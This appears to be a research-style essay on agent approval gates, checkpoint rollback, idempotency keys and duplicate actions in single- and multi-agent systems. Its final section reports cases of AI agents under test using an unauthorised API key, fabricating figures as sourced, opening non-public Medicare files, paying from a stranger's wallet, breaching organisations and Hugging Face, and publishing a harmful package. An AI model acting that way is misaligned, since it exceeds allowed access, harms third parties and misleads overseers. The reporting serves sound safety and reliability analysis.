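*SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a runtime for personal agents, argues that a person should authorise actions with sufficiently serious consequences before they are released, and that the runtime should be able to wait however long the person takes. A person can also check information outside the request, for instance by phoning the supplier, and can be held responsible for the decision. *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise suggests stronger warnings or a further confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse.

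The objection to human approval is that it becomes a formality at high volume. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that users who get too many requests start approving them without reading them. This can be worse than having no approval step if the company relaxes its other checks because someone has signed off.

Both sides could accept requiring a person's approval for a few actions, but not for all. They disagree about whether a system can pick out those few. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an arrangement in which, as in Kairos, rules block some actions, release others and leave the rest to a person. The rules depend on how reversible an action is and how much damage it could do, so a misclassified action can be released without a person seeing it. Reversibility alone also doesn't limit approval to a few actions. In Waghmare and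 Sufi's replay, the software would have asked for approval more than once per run on average, even without an attack.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how existing products ask for approval. Letting users choose "always allow" reduces fatigue but gradually widens what the agent may do without asking. Screening each action by its risk is the only method that is claimed to combine few requests with high security, but the paper found no commercial product that used it. Most products show the user a raw command on a single line. For file edits, some show a preview of the changed text, which is far more informative.

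The purchasing company could ask for approval only when a payment goes to an account it has never paid before. If 20 of its 2,000 monthly payments do, that is about one request per working day, few enough for somebody to phone each supplier on a number from the company's own records and ask for its bank details. The call would have exposed the wrong invoice on Monday, but this check would not catch a payment for goods that never arrived if the company had already been paying that account for years.

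## What happens when an agent is rolled back after an action has got out?

Suppose the purchasing agent receives a correct invoice for 20,000 dollars and pays it after every check has passed. The software crashes before saving a new checkpoint and, after restarting, restores the agent to a point before the payment. The invoice appears unpaid, so the agent pays it again. This time it notices a 2% discount for early payment and sends 19,600 dollars. The supplier now has 39,600 dollars, and the agent's records show only the second payment.

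A conventional program would probably have sent the same request twice, but a language model may send a different one the second time, even with the randomness in its output switched off. Zheng and colleagues note that rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text.

In one experiment, an agent made a transfer through a simulated bank that rejected any repeated reference number. When researchers restored the agent to a checkpoint taken just before the transfer, it paid twice in all ten trials. It never paid twice in ten trials without a restore. The experiment used one model and one kind of payment, but Zheng and colleagues found user reports of similar problems, including repeated emails and customer charges, for all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed. None of the frameworks guarantees that an external action happens exactly once.

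### Why the bank misses the second payment

Whether an idempotency key stops the second payment depends on how the company's software makes it:

| What the key is made from | After the restore | Does the bank recognise the repeat? |
|---|---|---|
| A random number that the agent picks | The agent picks a new number | No |
| The payee, account and amount | The amount has changed | No |
| The invoice number and the step, such as "pay invoice 2086" | Both are the same | Yes, while the bank still stores the key |

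A key made from the request can also cause the bank to drop a legitimate payment. If the company owes a supplier 500 dollars on each of two invoices, both payments have the same payee, account and amount, so they get the same key and the bank would drop the second. A key made from the invoice number prevents both duplicate payments and wrongly dropped ones, provided that the runtime creates it and the model cannot change it. It still fails to prevent a duplicate if the company restores Monday's checkpoint on Thursday and the bank has deleted Monday's keys by then.

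### What logging would fix

For an agent to meet the piecewise deterministic assumption, the runtime has to log every model output and every tool reply. To make the payment replayable, it would:

1. save the model's output, including the payment request and its key;
2. send the request;
3. save the bank's reply before the agent uses it.

After a crash, the runtime gives the agent the saved outputs and replies instead of calling the model and the bank again. The agent returns to where it was, with a record that it paid 20,000 dollars. If the crash came between steps 2 and 3, the runtime has a request without a reply. It can send the same request again with the same key if the bank supports keys. Otherwise, it has to find out some other way whether the money left.

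If the company rolls the agent back because of a wrong decision, it has to let the model choose again instead of replaying the log. It then needs a record of the actions that have already left the system.

In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five agent frameworks and found that no two handled completed work the same way when a run resumed. LangGraph did not repeat completed work after a pause for a person's approval, but did repeat it after a crash. CrewAI repeated completed steps that had effects, although its documentation promises otherwise. LlamaIndex Workflows openly repeats some work and tells developers to make it safe to repeat. A developer who moves a payment workflow from one framework to another gets no warning of the difference.

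Khan also had several processes answer the same paused approval request at once. In 36 of 40 test settings, every process carried out the approved action. A shared record that let only one process claim the approval prevented this.

A runtime cannot close the gap just by choosing when to save. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the checkpoint that recorded it:

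| Order | What can go wrong after the restore | Failures in 96 workflows |
|---|---|---|
| Act, then record | The agent repeats the action | 90 |
| Record, then act | The agent skips an action that never happened | 93 |

These numbers show that neither order is safe, but they don't measure how often a crash falls in the gap, because the interruption always fell there. Wu and colleagues conclude that the runtime needs more than ordering, such as idempotency keys, transactions that include the receiving service, or a lasting record of effects. If the agent recorded that it was about to pay, the restored agent would at least know to check with the bank first.

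### Five failures after a restore

Repeating an action is one of five failures Wu and colleagues describe. They ask whether the agent's state, its permissions and its past effects could have occurred together in a run without a rollback. Each failure is a mismatch among the saved state, the state the checkpoint doesn't cover and the outside world, or between the old run and the new one.

| Failure | Example | Share of 1,735 runs |
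|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint omits something the agent needs | The agent's notes mark an invoice file as checked, but the file has reverted to an unchecked version | 67.2% |
| The saved parts come from different moments | The conversation dates from after a correction, the file from before it | 28.2% |
| The outside world no longer fits the saved state | A saved list of recipients includes somebody who has left the company | 11.4% |
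| The agent chooses differently the second time | It pays 19,600 dollars instead of 20,000 | 67.7% |
| The agent has lost the record of an external effect | It pays an invoice that it has already paid | 2.3% |

To get these shares, the researchers ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five systems, restored each run to a randomly chosen checkpoint and reran it from there. They counted a difference only if it could change the task's outcome. Language-model agents did the analysis. A manual check of every case found few mistakes, but the analysis had missed a tenth of the lost external effects.

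The 2.3% is a poor guide for a purchasing agent because most of the tasks involved local files, databases or a simulated household, so few runs had an external effect to lose. Almost every run of a purchasing agent has an external effect. The 67.7% is more worrying because it suggests that a restored agent often won't send the same request again.

Saving more of the computer solves only part of the problem. E2B, which saves a virtual machine's files and memory, had neither of the first two failures. Its restored agents still chose differently in about half the runs, and in 55 of 347 runs the outside world no longer matched the agent's state.

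Saved notes can also cause trouble when they use expressions whose meaning depends on context. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 of these in the agents' state, most often "now" and "current state". If an agent notes on Monday that it should pay everything due today, and reads the note again on Thursday, it will select different invoices. Wu and colleagues recommend storing the actual date.

These failures are also a security problem. An outsider who can make an agent fail at the right moment may be able to trigger a second payment. Wu and colleagues showed this in a test where one approval led to two payments.

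### A log that the rollback does not touch

ACRFence, a design by Zheng and colleagues, would record each irreversible call between the agent and its tools. The log contains the tool's name, the arguments and the branch of the agent's history that made the call. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the log. It ignores details that normally vary, such as reference numbers and times, and looks at those that express what the agent wants, such as the recipient and the amount. There are three possible outcomes:

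| The new call | What ACRFence does |
|---|---|
| Has the same purpose as a recorded one | Returns the recorded reply and sends nothing |
| Differs in purpose | Blocks the call, shows the earlier one and requires an explicit new branch |
| Uses a credential that is already spent | Warns the agent before the call |

If the restored purchasing agent tries to pay 20,000 dollars again under a new reference number, ACRFence gives it the bank's first reply. If it tries to pay 19,600 dollars, ACRFence should block the payment. ACRFence would also block a corrected payment after the company has rolled the agent back to fix a wrong account number, although a new branch is justified in that case. Whoever opens the branch can see the first payment in the log and try to get the money back, which is called compensation.

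The third outcome is that the agent reuses an approval that is valid only once. After a rollback, it may again hold a manager's approval that it has already used, with no memory of using it. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a server that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it a second time in both attempts. A server that kept a list of used approvals rejected every reuse.

Zheng and colleagues have not yet built or tested ACRFence. The model it uses to compare calls could mistake a new payment for a repeat, in which case the agent would receive an old reply and treat the payment as made. It could also mistake a repeat for a new call, in which case ACRFence would block the call and someone would have to investigate. The first mistake is harder to notice.

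### When a request times out

An agent can also pay twice without any rollback. If the connection to the bank drops after the agent sends a payment request, the request may never have arrived, the bank's reply may have been lost after it made the payment, or the payment may still be in a queue. The agent gets the same error message in all three cases.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) puts a wrapper around each tool that checks for the intended result before trying again. If the result is there, the wrapper reports success. If it is missing, the wrapper repeats the request with the same key. If the evidence is unclear, the wrapper waits and checks again.

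The simulator tests covered two tasks, activating a customer's account and recording an invoice, with 25 runs for each method and fault level. At the highest fault level, a call had a 35% chance of timing out after it was sent, and other faults could also occur.

| Fault level | Customer task: duplicates when retrying at once | Customer task: when checking first | Invoice task: duplicates when retrying at once | Invoice task: when checking first |
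|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Medium | 44% | 16% | 52% | 16% |
| High | 72% | 20% | 76% | 20% |

The agent that retried at once was also told not to use keys, so the table doesn't separate the benefit of checking from that of keys. A further test on the customer task isolated the effect of retrying. An agent that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs and produced duplicates in 20%, compared with 72% and 28% for one that checked and then retried. Checking what had happened seems to have mattered more than retrying.

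The wrapper makes its key from the agent's name, the kind of action, the action's content and the time period. A restored agent that changes the payment amount would therefore get a new key, and only the wrapper's check could then prevent a second payment.

### When the check finds nothing

Checking the bank's list of payments can also mislead the agent. The list may be out of date, or it may be accurate while the first request is still waiting. If the agent finds no payment and pays again, the first payment may go through an hour later.

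Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, handle this by keeping a set *B* of all the states that the outside world could be in. After each action *a*, such as a query or a wait, the software receives an observation *o* and keeps only the states that fit it:

B′ = { f(s, a) : s ∈ B and obs(s, a) = o }

Here f(*s*, *a*) is the state after taking action *a* in state *s*, and obs(*s*, *a*) is what the software would observe. The software may query, wait, send again, compensate or hand the task to a person. It rules out any action that would cause a new violation, such as a duplicate, in any of the remaining states, however unlikely that state is. It certifies a task as complete only if the goal holds safely in all of those states.

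Suppose the bank guarantees that it executes an accepted payment within two hours and lists it within ten minutes after that. If the list is empty just after the timeout, the payment may still be pending or not yet listed. If the list is still empty after two hours and ten minutes, neither is possible, and the agent can safely pay again. If the bank recognises the request's idempotency key, the agent can resend the request with the same key at once, because the second request cannot create a second payment. With neither a key nor a time guarantee, the task may have to remain unresolved.

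In 37 simulated cases, Zhu and colleagues compared ways of choosing among the permitted actions. Simple rules and a planner that looked several steps ahead each certified 28 completions. The planner saved 4 of 192 units of simulated fees but needed 9.5 seconds of computation in total, compared with 0.14 seconds for the rules. In one of the remaining cases, the intended effect had occurred, but no available evidence could prove it. No policy retried without the safety check, so the comparison does not show how many duplicates the check prevented.

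They also let two small language models propose the actions, with the same check blocking unsafe ones. The models certified 9 of 58 runs when given only the evidence, and 30 when also given the planner's recommended next step. With the recommendation, 123 of their 272 proposals were unsafe, compared with 317 of 399 without it. The simple rules completed 76% of a set that included all the models' cases, while the models with the recommendation completed 52%. This favours leaving retry decisions to ordinary code.

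When no payment is found, Mansoor and colleagues' wrapper tries again, while Zhu and colleagues' software first checks whether the original request could still take effect. The second approach is safer but needs more information. In the tests, the software received a complete list of the ways each service might behave, which few real services would provide. The studies measure different things on different tasks, so comparing their percentages does not show which method recovers better.

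### Task skill and recovery skill

An agent can be good at a task and bad at recovering from a fault in it. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, measured the two separately. They ran each workflow twice with the same random seed, once normally and once with a fault, and computed

recovery rate = runs that succeed both normally and with the fault / runs that succeed normally

They also count requests sent, changes committed and intended results separately. If the purchasing agent sends three payment requests and the bank carries out two, the company has only one paid invoice. A test that checked only whether the invoice was paid would pass the agent despite the extra payment.

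In the main study, two small open models handled 12 workflows, such as renewing a subscription or making a wire transfer. In every fault, the service made the change but its reply was lost. The agents succeeded in 83.5% of normal runs, but their recovery rate was only 46.7%. Simply retrying produced duplicates in 53.3% of trials.

Two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did no better. They succeeded in 79.2% of normal runs but recovered in only 21.5% with simple retries. Adding idempotency keys raised the recovery rate to only 33.2%, because just three of the 12 services supported them. When Sah and colleagues added key support to all 12, the recovery rate reached 97.2% and the duplicates disappeared. Most of the remaining failures came from empty or invalid model responses.

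The receiving service therefore made more difference than the choice of model. However, the keys came from each call's arguments, and none of the agents went back to a checkpoint, so the test doesn't cover an agent that goes back to one and chooses a different amount.

The moment of the fault also mattered. On four workflows, the commercial models had these recovery rates:

| Method | Fault before the change | Fault halfway through | Reply lost after the change |
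|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Retry with keys | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Check, then retry | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

If an agent fails before its action changes the outside system, a retry is harmless. If it fails halfway through a workflow, an idempotency key for a single call cannot repair the steps left unfinished. In tests by Sah and colleagues, checking the system's state before retrying allowed the agent to finish one of four such workflows. The agent could see that the new service was already running, so it only had to redirect the traffic. In another workflow, an interrupted Git operation left a lock file that blocked every further attempt. The researchers added the checking method after their main study. Keys led plain retries by 10.7 points in the main study, but with only 12 simulated workflows, the researchers could not establish that keys were better overall.

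### How much research covers rollback

Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified for their survey, 269 dealt with retrieving state and 27 had a rollback mechanism. None reported how often recovery from corrupted state succeeded or what resources it used.

The 27 also cover three different abilities: reverting stored information, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing an effect that has already reached the outside world. Ding and colleagues consider the last even rarer but give no separate count. They searched for work on rollback, so the number is probably not small because they overlooked the subject, although they describe their collection as a map of the field and not a census. The collection also predates the studies by Wu, Khan, Mansoor, Zhu, Sah and their colleagues, which appeared between August and October 2026 and tested recovery mainly on benchmark tasks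 and simulated services.

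## How far must a rollback spread when other agents have acted on the result?

When several agents share a task, rolling one of them back can leave the others relying on work that no longer exists. Suppose the purchasing company replaces its single agent with three. A reader takes the details from each invoice, a payer makes the payment, and a notifier emails the supplier. On Monday, the reader misreads a digit in an account number. The payer sends $50,000 to the wrong account and tells the notifier, which emails the supplier a confirmation. On Thursday, the supplier asks for its money, and the company traces the mistake to the reader.

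If the company rolls the reader back to a state before it read the invoice, the payer holds a message that the reader has no record of sending. This makes the payer an orphan, and the term also fits actions that depend on such a message, like the payment.

The dependency set Dep<sub>H</sub>(*s*) contains everything that influenced an effect. To find the orphans, the company follows the same relation forwards, from the misreading *e* to everything that it influenced:

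Orphans(*e*) = { *x* : *e* ∈ Dep<sub>H</sub>(*x*) }

| Orphan | Where it is | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The reader's notes since the misreading | Inside | Roll back |
| The reader's message to the payer | Inside | Discard |
| The payer's conversation since that message | Inside | Roll back |
| The payment | Outside | Ask for the money back |
| The payer's message to the notifier | Inside | Discard |
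| The notifier's conversation since that message | Inside | Roll back |
| The confirmation email | Outside | Send a correction |

Before rolling back the payer and the notifier, the company should copy the payment reference and the text of the email, because it needs both to compensate.

### The domino effect

The table assumes that each agent can return to the moment just before the bad message arrived. If its last checkpoint before that moment is much older, the rollback can spread to work that the error never touched. Suppose the reader and the payer save their states at different times:

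- 9:00: Both agents start and save their initial states.
- 9:15: The reader sends the payer the details of invoice A.
- 9:30: The payer saves a checkpoint.
- 10:00: The payer asks the reader a question about invoice A.
- 10:30: The reader saves a checkpoint.
- 11:00: The reader misreads invoice B and sends the payer the details.

The reader goes back to 10:30. The payer has received the details of invoice B, so it must go back to 9:30, before it asked its question. But the reader's 10:30 checkpoint shows that question as received, so the reader must go back to 9:00. That undoes the message about invoice A, which the payer's 9:30 checkpoint shows as received, so the payer must also go back to 9:00. Both agents lose the whole morning's work because of an error in one invoice. If the payer has already paid invoice A correctly, the payer also loses its record of that payment.

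This is the *domino effect*, a term that Elnozahy and colleagues credit to a 1975 paper by Brian Randell. Their survey describes a way to compute how far a rollback must go:

1. Divide each agent's run into the stretches between its checkpoints.
2. Draw an arrow from each stretch to the same agent's next one, and from the stretch in which an agent sends a message to the stretch in which another receives it.
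3. Mark the stretch that has to be undone and every stretch that the arrows lead to from there.
4. Return each agent to the checkpoint just before its first marked stretch.

In the example, the arrows lead from the reader's stretch after 10:30 to all the others.

Coordinated checkpoints prevent the domino effect because they always form a consistent set. *Communication-induced checkpointing* also prevents it, by attaching extra information to ordinary messages. A receiver takes an additional checkpoint when this information suggests that an existing one might otherwise never fit into a consistent set. The company could also have every agent save its state before acting on any message. The payer would then return to 11:00, and its question about invoice A would not be undone.

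### Where to draw the border

The company has to decide whether the other agents are part of the outside world. If they are, each message between them is an output and must wait until somebody or something has checked it. If they are inside, they can exchange messages freely and only actions that leave the group have to wait, but each receiver must be able to roll back to its state before any message that turns out to be wrong. Cully and colleagues proposed the second arrangement for groups of servers protected by Remus.

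Suppose each check takes half an hour. If every agent counts as outside, the company checks the reader's message, the payment, the payer's message and the email, which adds two hours. If the three agents form a group, it checks only the payment and the email, which adds one hour. If the agents exchanged 20 messages about an invoice, the company would need 22 checks without the group and two with it.

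But the checks at the group's border have to cover more. Whoever checks the payment must also check the reader's work, because the misreading is in the payment's dependency set. A check of the payer's actions alone would miss the error, since the payer copied the account number faithfully.

### CoAgent: waiting for earlier agents

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, treat agents that share files, databases or servers as one group. The system gives the agents an order when they start, and the final result should match what they would have produced by working one after another in that order. They actually work at the same time. Each tool that changes something has three parts:

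- *prepare* saves whatever an undo would need, such as a copy of a database before its deletion;
- *exec* makes the change;
- *reverse* restores the earlier state.

If an agent's change affects something an agent later in the order has already read, CoAgent notifies the later agent, which decides whether its plan still holds and repairs only the affected steps. If changes arrive in the wrong order, the software undoes and reapplies them itself.

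Some tools, such as those that send outside mail or make payments, have no reverse operation. CoAgent refuses calls to these tools until every agent earlier in the order has committed. In the purchasing example, the payment would wait for the reader to commit, and the email would wait for both the reader and the payer. Calls must wait even for unrelated work, so one slow agent can delay every payment by agents later in the order. Atomix's frontiers make an action wait only for earlier work on the same resources.

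Lyu and colleagues tested ten pairs of tasks, half office work and half repairs to a live server system, and ran each pair ten times with each method. In one pair, an agent replaced a faulty version of several programs while another made a test copy of one of them. Without coordination, the second agent copied the faulty version before the repair, the first overlooked the new copy, and both reported success.

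Uncoordinated agents got 13% of the runs right. CoAgent finished 1.4 times as fast as agents working one after another, with a success rate about 5% lower and 1.15 times as many tokens. Locking everything an agent read or changed until the agent finished gave almost no speedup (1.04 times), because the agents kept blocking each other. Restarting an agent after every conflict was slower than having the agents work one after another and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

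In the five of 100 runs that failed, the later agent received a notification but misjudged whether it mattered. The main results do not measure the effect of the hold on irreversible calls separately, so they are stronger evidence for the notifications and the undo than for the hold.

CoAgent also assumes that each agent would do its task correctly if it ran alone, but the reader got its task wrong. Once the reader commits, CoAgent releases the payment and deletes the data saved for undoing the reader's changes. The gate holds the payment while earlier agents are still working, but it doesn't catch a wrong answer from an agent that has finished.

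### MemTX: waiting for unconfirmed notes

Agents can also pass errors to each other through a shared memory. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, separate writing something down from accepting it as true. A new record is *tentative*, and it must pass four checks before other agents can normally rely on it:

1. Its writer is confident enough, or its source has enough authority.
2. It is valid at the current time.
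3. It does not conflict with another record on the same subject.
4. Nothing it derives from is about to be withdrawn.

MemTX blocks an irreversible call while any tentative record outside the caller's own view is awaiting a decision. The payer could not pay while the reader's account number was tentative. But an unrelated tentative note from a fourth agent would also block the payment.

The conflict check might catch the misread digit. If the memory already held the supplier's account number from an equally trusted source, MemTX would set the new number aside for a person to review. For a new supplier, MemTX would have no stored number to compare it with, so the wrong number could pass.

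When an accepted record turns out to be wrong, MemTX follows its recorded descendants, withdrawing beliefs that depend on the record and setting aside summaries for rebuilding. It logs a compensation for reversible actions and lists irreversible ones as "leaked". It does not carry out the compensation, so the company would get a list containing the payment and the email but would still have to deal with the bank and the supplier.

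The main test used 90 cases, 60 with a trap and 30 in which the agent should simply act. MemTX completed between 75.6% and 95.6% of them across five language models and came first with four. With GPT-5.5, the strongest model, a modified version of Cordon scored 77.8% against MemTX's 75.6%, a statistical tie. In 24 simulated refund cases, MemTX was the only one of nine methods that never acted on a wrong value with any model. Li, Wang and colleagues wrote the test cases themselves and reimplemented most of the competing systems, so the margins may be smaller elsewhere. The language-model tests also used the weaker of MemTX's two gates. The stronger gate requires at least one fully confirmed record, which need not relate to the action.

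Every method failed with every model on one group of harder cases. In these cases, an agent copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on the summary. The agent hadn't recorded where the information came from, so the software had no link to follow. A company that relies on such links to find orphans would miss orphans like these.

### When a single agent may go back

Rolling back only the agent that failed saves work, but it can leave later work based on a result that has been undone. *DART* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of one subtask that finds a meeting time and another that sends the invitations. If the first subtask turns out to have used an outdated calendar, the software can easily restore and rerun that subtask. But the new result may be a different time, and the participants will still have invitations for the old one.

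DART lets a subtask go back only if all of the following hold:

- it can identify exactly which subtask failed;
- that subtask has a suitable checkpoint of its own;
- the restore does not reach into other subtasks;
- no later subtask has committed work based on its output;
- the rules for its effects allow the rollback.

Otherwise, DART blocks the local rollback and runs the whole task again.

The researchers injected failures into three kinds of task: navigation, filling in a schedule, and diagnosis. When part of the work was already committed, rolling the failed subtask back to its beginning never succeeded. DART succeeded every time and repeated a median of one or two steps, compared with 16.5 to 29 for rerunning the whole task. In a separate audit of 47 recoveries, DART allowed 35 and blocked 12, and the researchers found no mistakes in either group. If those 35 are a fair sample, the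 true rate of unsafe rollbacks could still be as high as about 8%.

DART handles only failures that are evident when they occur, such as a timeout or a missing input, and developers must review the rules for each subtask beforehand. It would not check the misread account number on Monday. On Thursday, once the error was known, its rule would correctly forbid rolling back only the reader, because the payer would already have used the reader's output. Rerunning the whole task instead would pay the supplier's invoice a second time unless something prevented the duplicate. A full rerun is safe only if every action in it is harmless to repeat, although Yang and colleagues call it always safe.

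### Undoing only what depends on the error

*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) also follows dependencies between agents. It records a task's steps in a graph that shows which steps need the results of others. If a step fails, the system notifies the steps that depend on it, which are then rolled back or replanned while other work continues.

In 25 simulated cases of two to five agents competing for shared resources, each of ten models completed 0 to 5 cases without SAFEFLOW and 15 to 25 with it. These tests measured locking and scheduling, so the improvement does not show that the rollback finds all the affected steps.

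Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027), in *Tracking State Footprints*, propose a more complete version. The software that coordinates the agents would record each task's *footprint*, which is everything it reads and writes in its own context, the shared plan and outside services. After a failure, the software would discard only what depends on the failed write and keep a ledger of compensations for effects it cannot reverse. If the payer had also handled an unrelated invoice, that payment would stand. Mraz and colleagues have not tested the recovery.

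They measured what goes wrong when nobody tracks footprints. In one of their four coding tasks, an agent deleted an attribute that another agent's code still used. The plan did not list this dependency, so every agent reported success and the error appeared only in the final tests. Running agents in parallel in the planned order took about 40% less time than running them one by one, but produced errors. After a model added the missing dependencies to the plan, the agents succeeded and were still 1.23 times as fast as agents running one by one. Each result is an average of only five runs.

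Such a rollback needs an accurate record of which agent read what, because it will miss orphans if reads are missing from the record. Lyu and colleagues cite an earlier system, S-Bus, that reconstructed agents' reads from their web traffic. In a coding workload, 74% of the reads did not appear in that traffic. Mraz and colleagues suggest recording everything an agent observes through its tools and instructions, which would miss fewer reads. But a language model takes its whole conversation as input for each decision. If the payer reads the wrong details for invoice B and then pays invoice C in the same conversation, a strict record makes the payment for C depend on the error in B. Recording dependencies this broadly brings back the domino effect. Starting a new conversation for each invoice would avoid much of this problem.

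### How far errors travel

The size of a rollback also depends on how readily agents adopt each other's mistakes. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a single false claim in groups of agents and counted how many came to state it or rely on it. Their model gives the probability *s<sub>i</sub>* that agent *i* has adopted the claim after each round of messages:

s<sub>i</sub>(t + 1) = (1 − δ) s<sub>i</sub>(t) + (1 − s<sub>i</sub>(t)) · [1 − ∏<sub>j</sub> (1 − β s<sub>j</sub>(t))]

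The product covers every agent *j* whose messages agent *i* reads. The parameter *β* is the chance that one such agent passes on the claim in a round, and *δ* is the chance that an agent drops it again. Xie and colleagues fitted both to their experiments:

| Arrangement of the agents | β | δ | Agents that held the false claim at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central agent linked to the others | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
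| Layers, each passing messages to the next | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Layers with links inside each layer | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| No centre, with agents linked to one another | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

An agent almost never dropped a claim it had adopted. In the arrangement without a centre, each link passed on the claim less often, but an agent with several misinformed neighbours had several chances to adopt it. With four such neighbours, its chance of adopting the claim in one round is 1 − 0.63⁴, or about 84%.

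Xie and colleagues also derive a warning sign. An error grows in its early stages if *βρ* > *δ*, where *ρ*, the spectral radius of the network, is calculated from the links between agents. This test gives no warning for the three purchasing agents, because *ρ* is zero when messages never flow in a loop. An error can still do damage there without growing. If each agent passes it on with probability 0.92, as in the layered groups, it reaches the notifier about 85% of the time.

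A filter that traces claims through the messages kept the group from ending up with the error in at least 89% of runs. The experiments used planted claims in groups that talk over several rounds, so the percentages do not predict how often a misread invoice would spread, but they suggest that a company that finds an error late should expect it to have reached most of a closely linked group.

### When the agents have different owners

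A company can roll back its own agents, but it cannot order a supplier or a shipping firm to do the same. Even willing firms may not be able to repair their systems at the same time. *Asynchronous Intrusion Recovery for Interconnected Web Services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) describes Aire, a system for connected services that have to undo an attack. Each service repairs its own records and asks the services it had contacted to repair theirs. A service that is offline can make its repairs later, and each service decides whether to accept a request. Some services are therefore repaired before others, and one that refuses stays unrepaired.

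Suppose the purchasing company's agent orders a delivery by mistake, and the shipping firm's agent hires a driver. The company rolls its agent back and asks the firm to cancel, but the firm refuses because it has already paid the driver. In the survey's terms, the shipping firm now behaves like the outside world process. If the company has deleted the order, its records will conflict with the firm's, and it will be billed for a delivery it has no record of ordering. The company should keep the order on its books, and then sell the goods, pay a cancellation fee or accept the delivery.

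Whether a partner counts as inside the system therefore depends as much on its consent as on its software. If the partner has not agreed in advance to cancel, the company should check the order before sending it, as it would any other output.

Mraz and colleagues propose that outside services build such an agreement into their design. A service would accept an identifier for the agent's task and pass it to any services it calls, so that one request could reverse everything done under that identifier. Changes would be tentative until the agent confirmed them. They leave open how long a service should keep a tentative change, and suggest that the change could be cancelled automatically after a time limit. With such a limit, the company could treat the shipping firm as inside the group until the company confirmed the order, and as outside from then on.

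## How long do agent errors go unnoticed?

The purchasing company found its wrong payment after three days because the supplier noticed that the money hadn't arrived. In several real cases from 2026, errors went unnoticed for weeks or months. The best documented cases come from AI developers testing their own models. These differ from a misread invoice, but the developers have published dates for them, and the actions reached other people's systems.

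Three of the cases come from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. On 15 May, one of its models used an API key without authorisation while looking for revenue figures for a Californian county. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, it failed to get the figures, invented some and presented them as coming from the requested source. On 18 June, an agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 26 June, a model that had no money to pay the fees for a coding task paid them from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. The money was test currency with no market value, according to Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet*.

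Anthropic found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The models mostly treated these systems as part of the exercise. In one case, a model published a harmful software package. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest incidents to April. On 11 July, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

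| Action | When | Who discovered it | Delay | What could be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used somebody else's API key | 15 May | OpenAI, 25 May | 10 days | The owner can replace the key |
| Opened non-public Medicare files | 18 June | OpenAI, 11 August | 54 days | The agency can delete a file the agent left behind, but OpenAI's agent has read the others |
| Paid from a stranger's wallet | 26 June | OpenAI, 25 September | 91 days | Little, because nobody has identified the owner |
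| Entered three organisations' systems | From April | Anthropic, 23–24 July | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | The organisations can change their passwords, but not recall copied data |
| Published a harmful package | Between April and July | The package registry's security software | About an hour | The registry removed it, after 15 systems had run it |
| Broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face | Days | Hugging Face can replace its credentials, but the agents had copied four private code collections |

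If each action had been held for a fixed time and then released unless someone had found the error, even a week's hold would have ended before OpenAI or Anthropic discovered anything in the first four rows. In the last two, people discovered the errors quickly because the actions had already happened where others could see them, so a hold would have delayed the discovery along with the action.

### Four delays in the Medicare case

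The delay continued after OpenAI discovered the Medicare case. The Australian Computer Society's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent's visit took place on 19 June, Australian time.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the files, 19 June | OpenAI's security team has noted the case, 12 August | 54 days |
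| OpenAI's note | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal, 10 September | 29 days |
| The email arrives | The agency's security staff first see it, 11 September | 35½ hours |
| Staff see the email | The agency takes the portal offline, 15 September | 4 days |

The agency therefore closed the portal 88 days after the agent's visit. OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI had written to a public mailbox that the agency checked once a day and that attracted hoaxes. Anthropic, by comparison, notified the organisations three days after identifying its cases, though it had not yet reached one of them when it published its account.

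Detection latency covers only the first of these delays. The others matter whenever the remedy depends on an outside party, as when the purchasing company wants a stranger's bank to return money. A company that discovers a wrong payment within a day can still lose the money if it investigates for a month before calling the bank.

### Signs that somebody saw in time

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff traced the alert to the agents and decided that the test did not need to stop. The attack on Hugging Face followed two weeks later.

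OpenAI (2026) credits Hugging Face's security team and its agents with detecting and stopping the activity on their servers. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, Hugging Face needed two days to end the attack after detecting it, and OpenAI confirmed roughly ten days after the intrusion that its models were responsible. How long the error went unnoticed depends on what counts as discovery. Hugging Face noticed within days, OpenAI knew what had happened after about ten days, and some OpenAI staff had seen related behaviour weeks before the attack.

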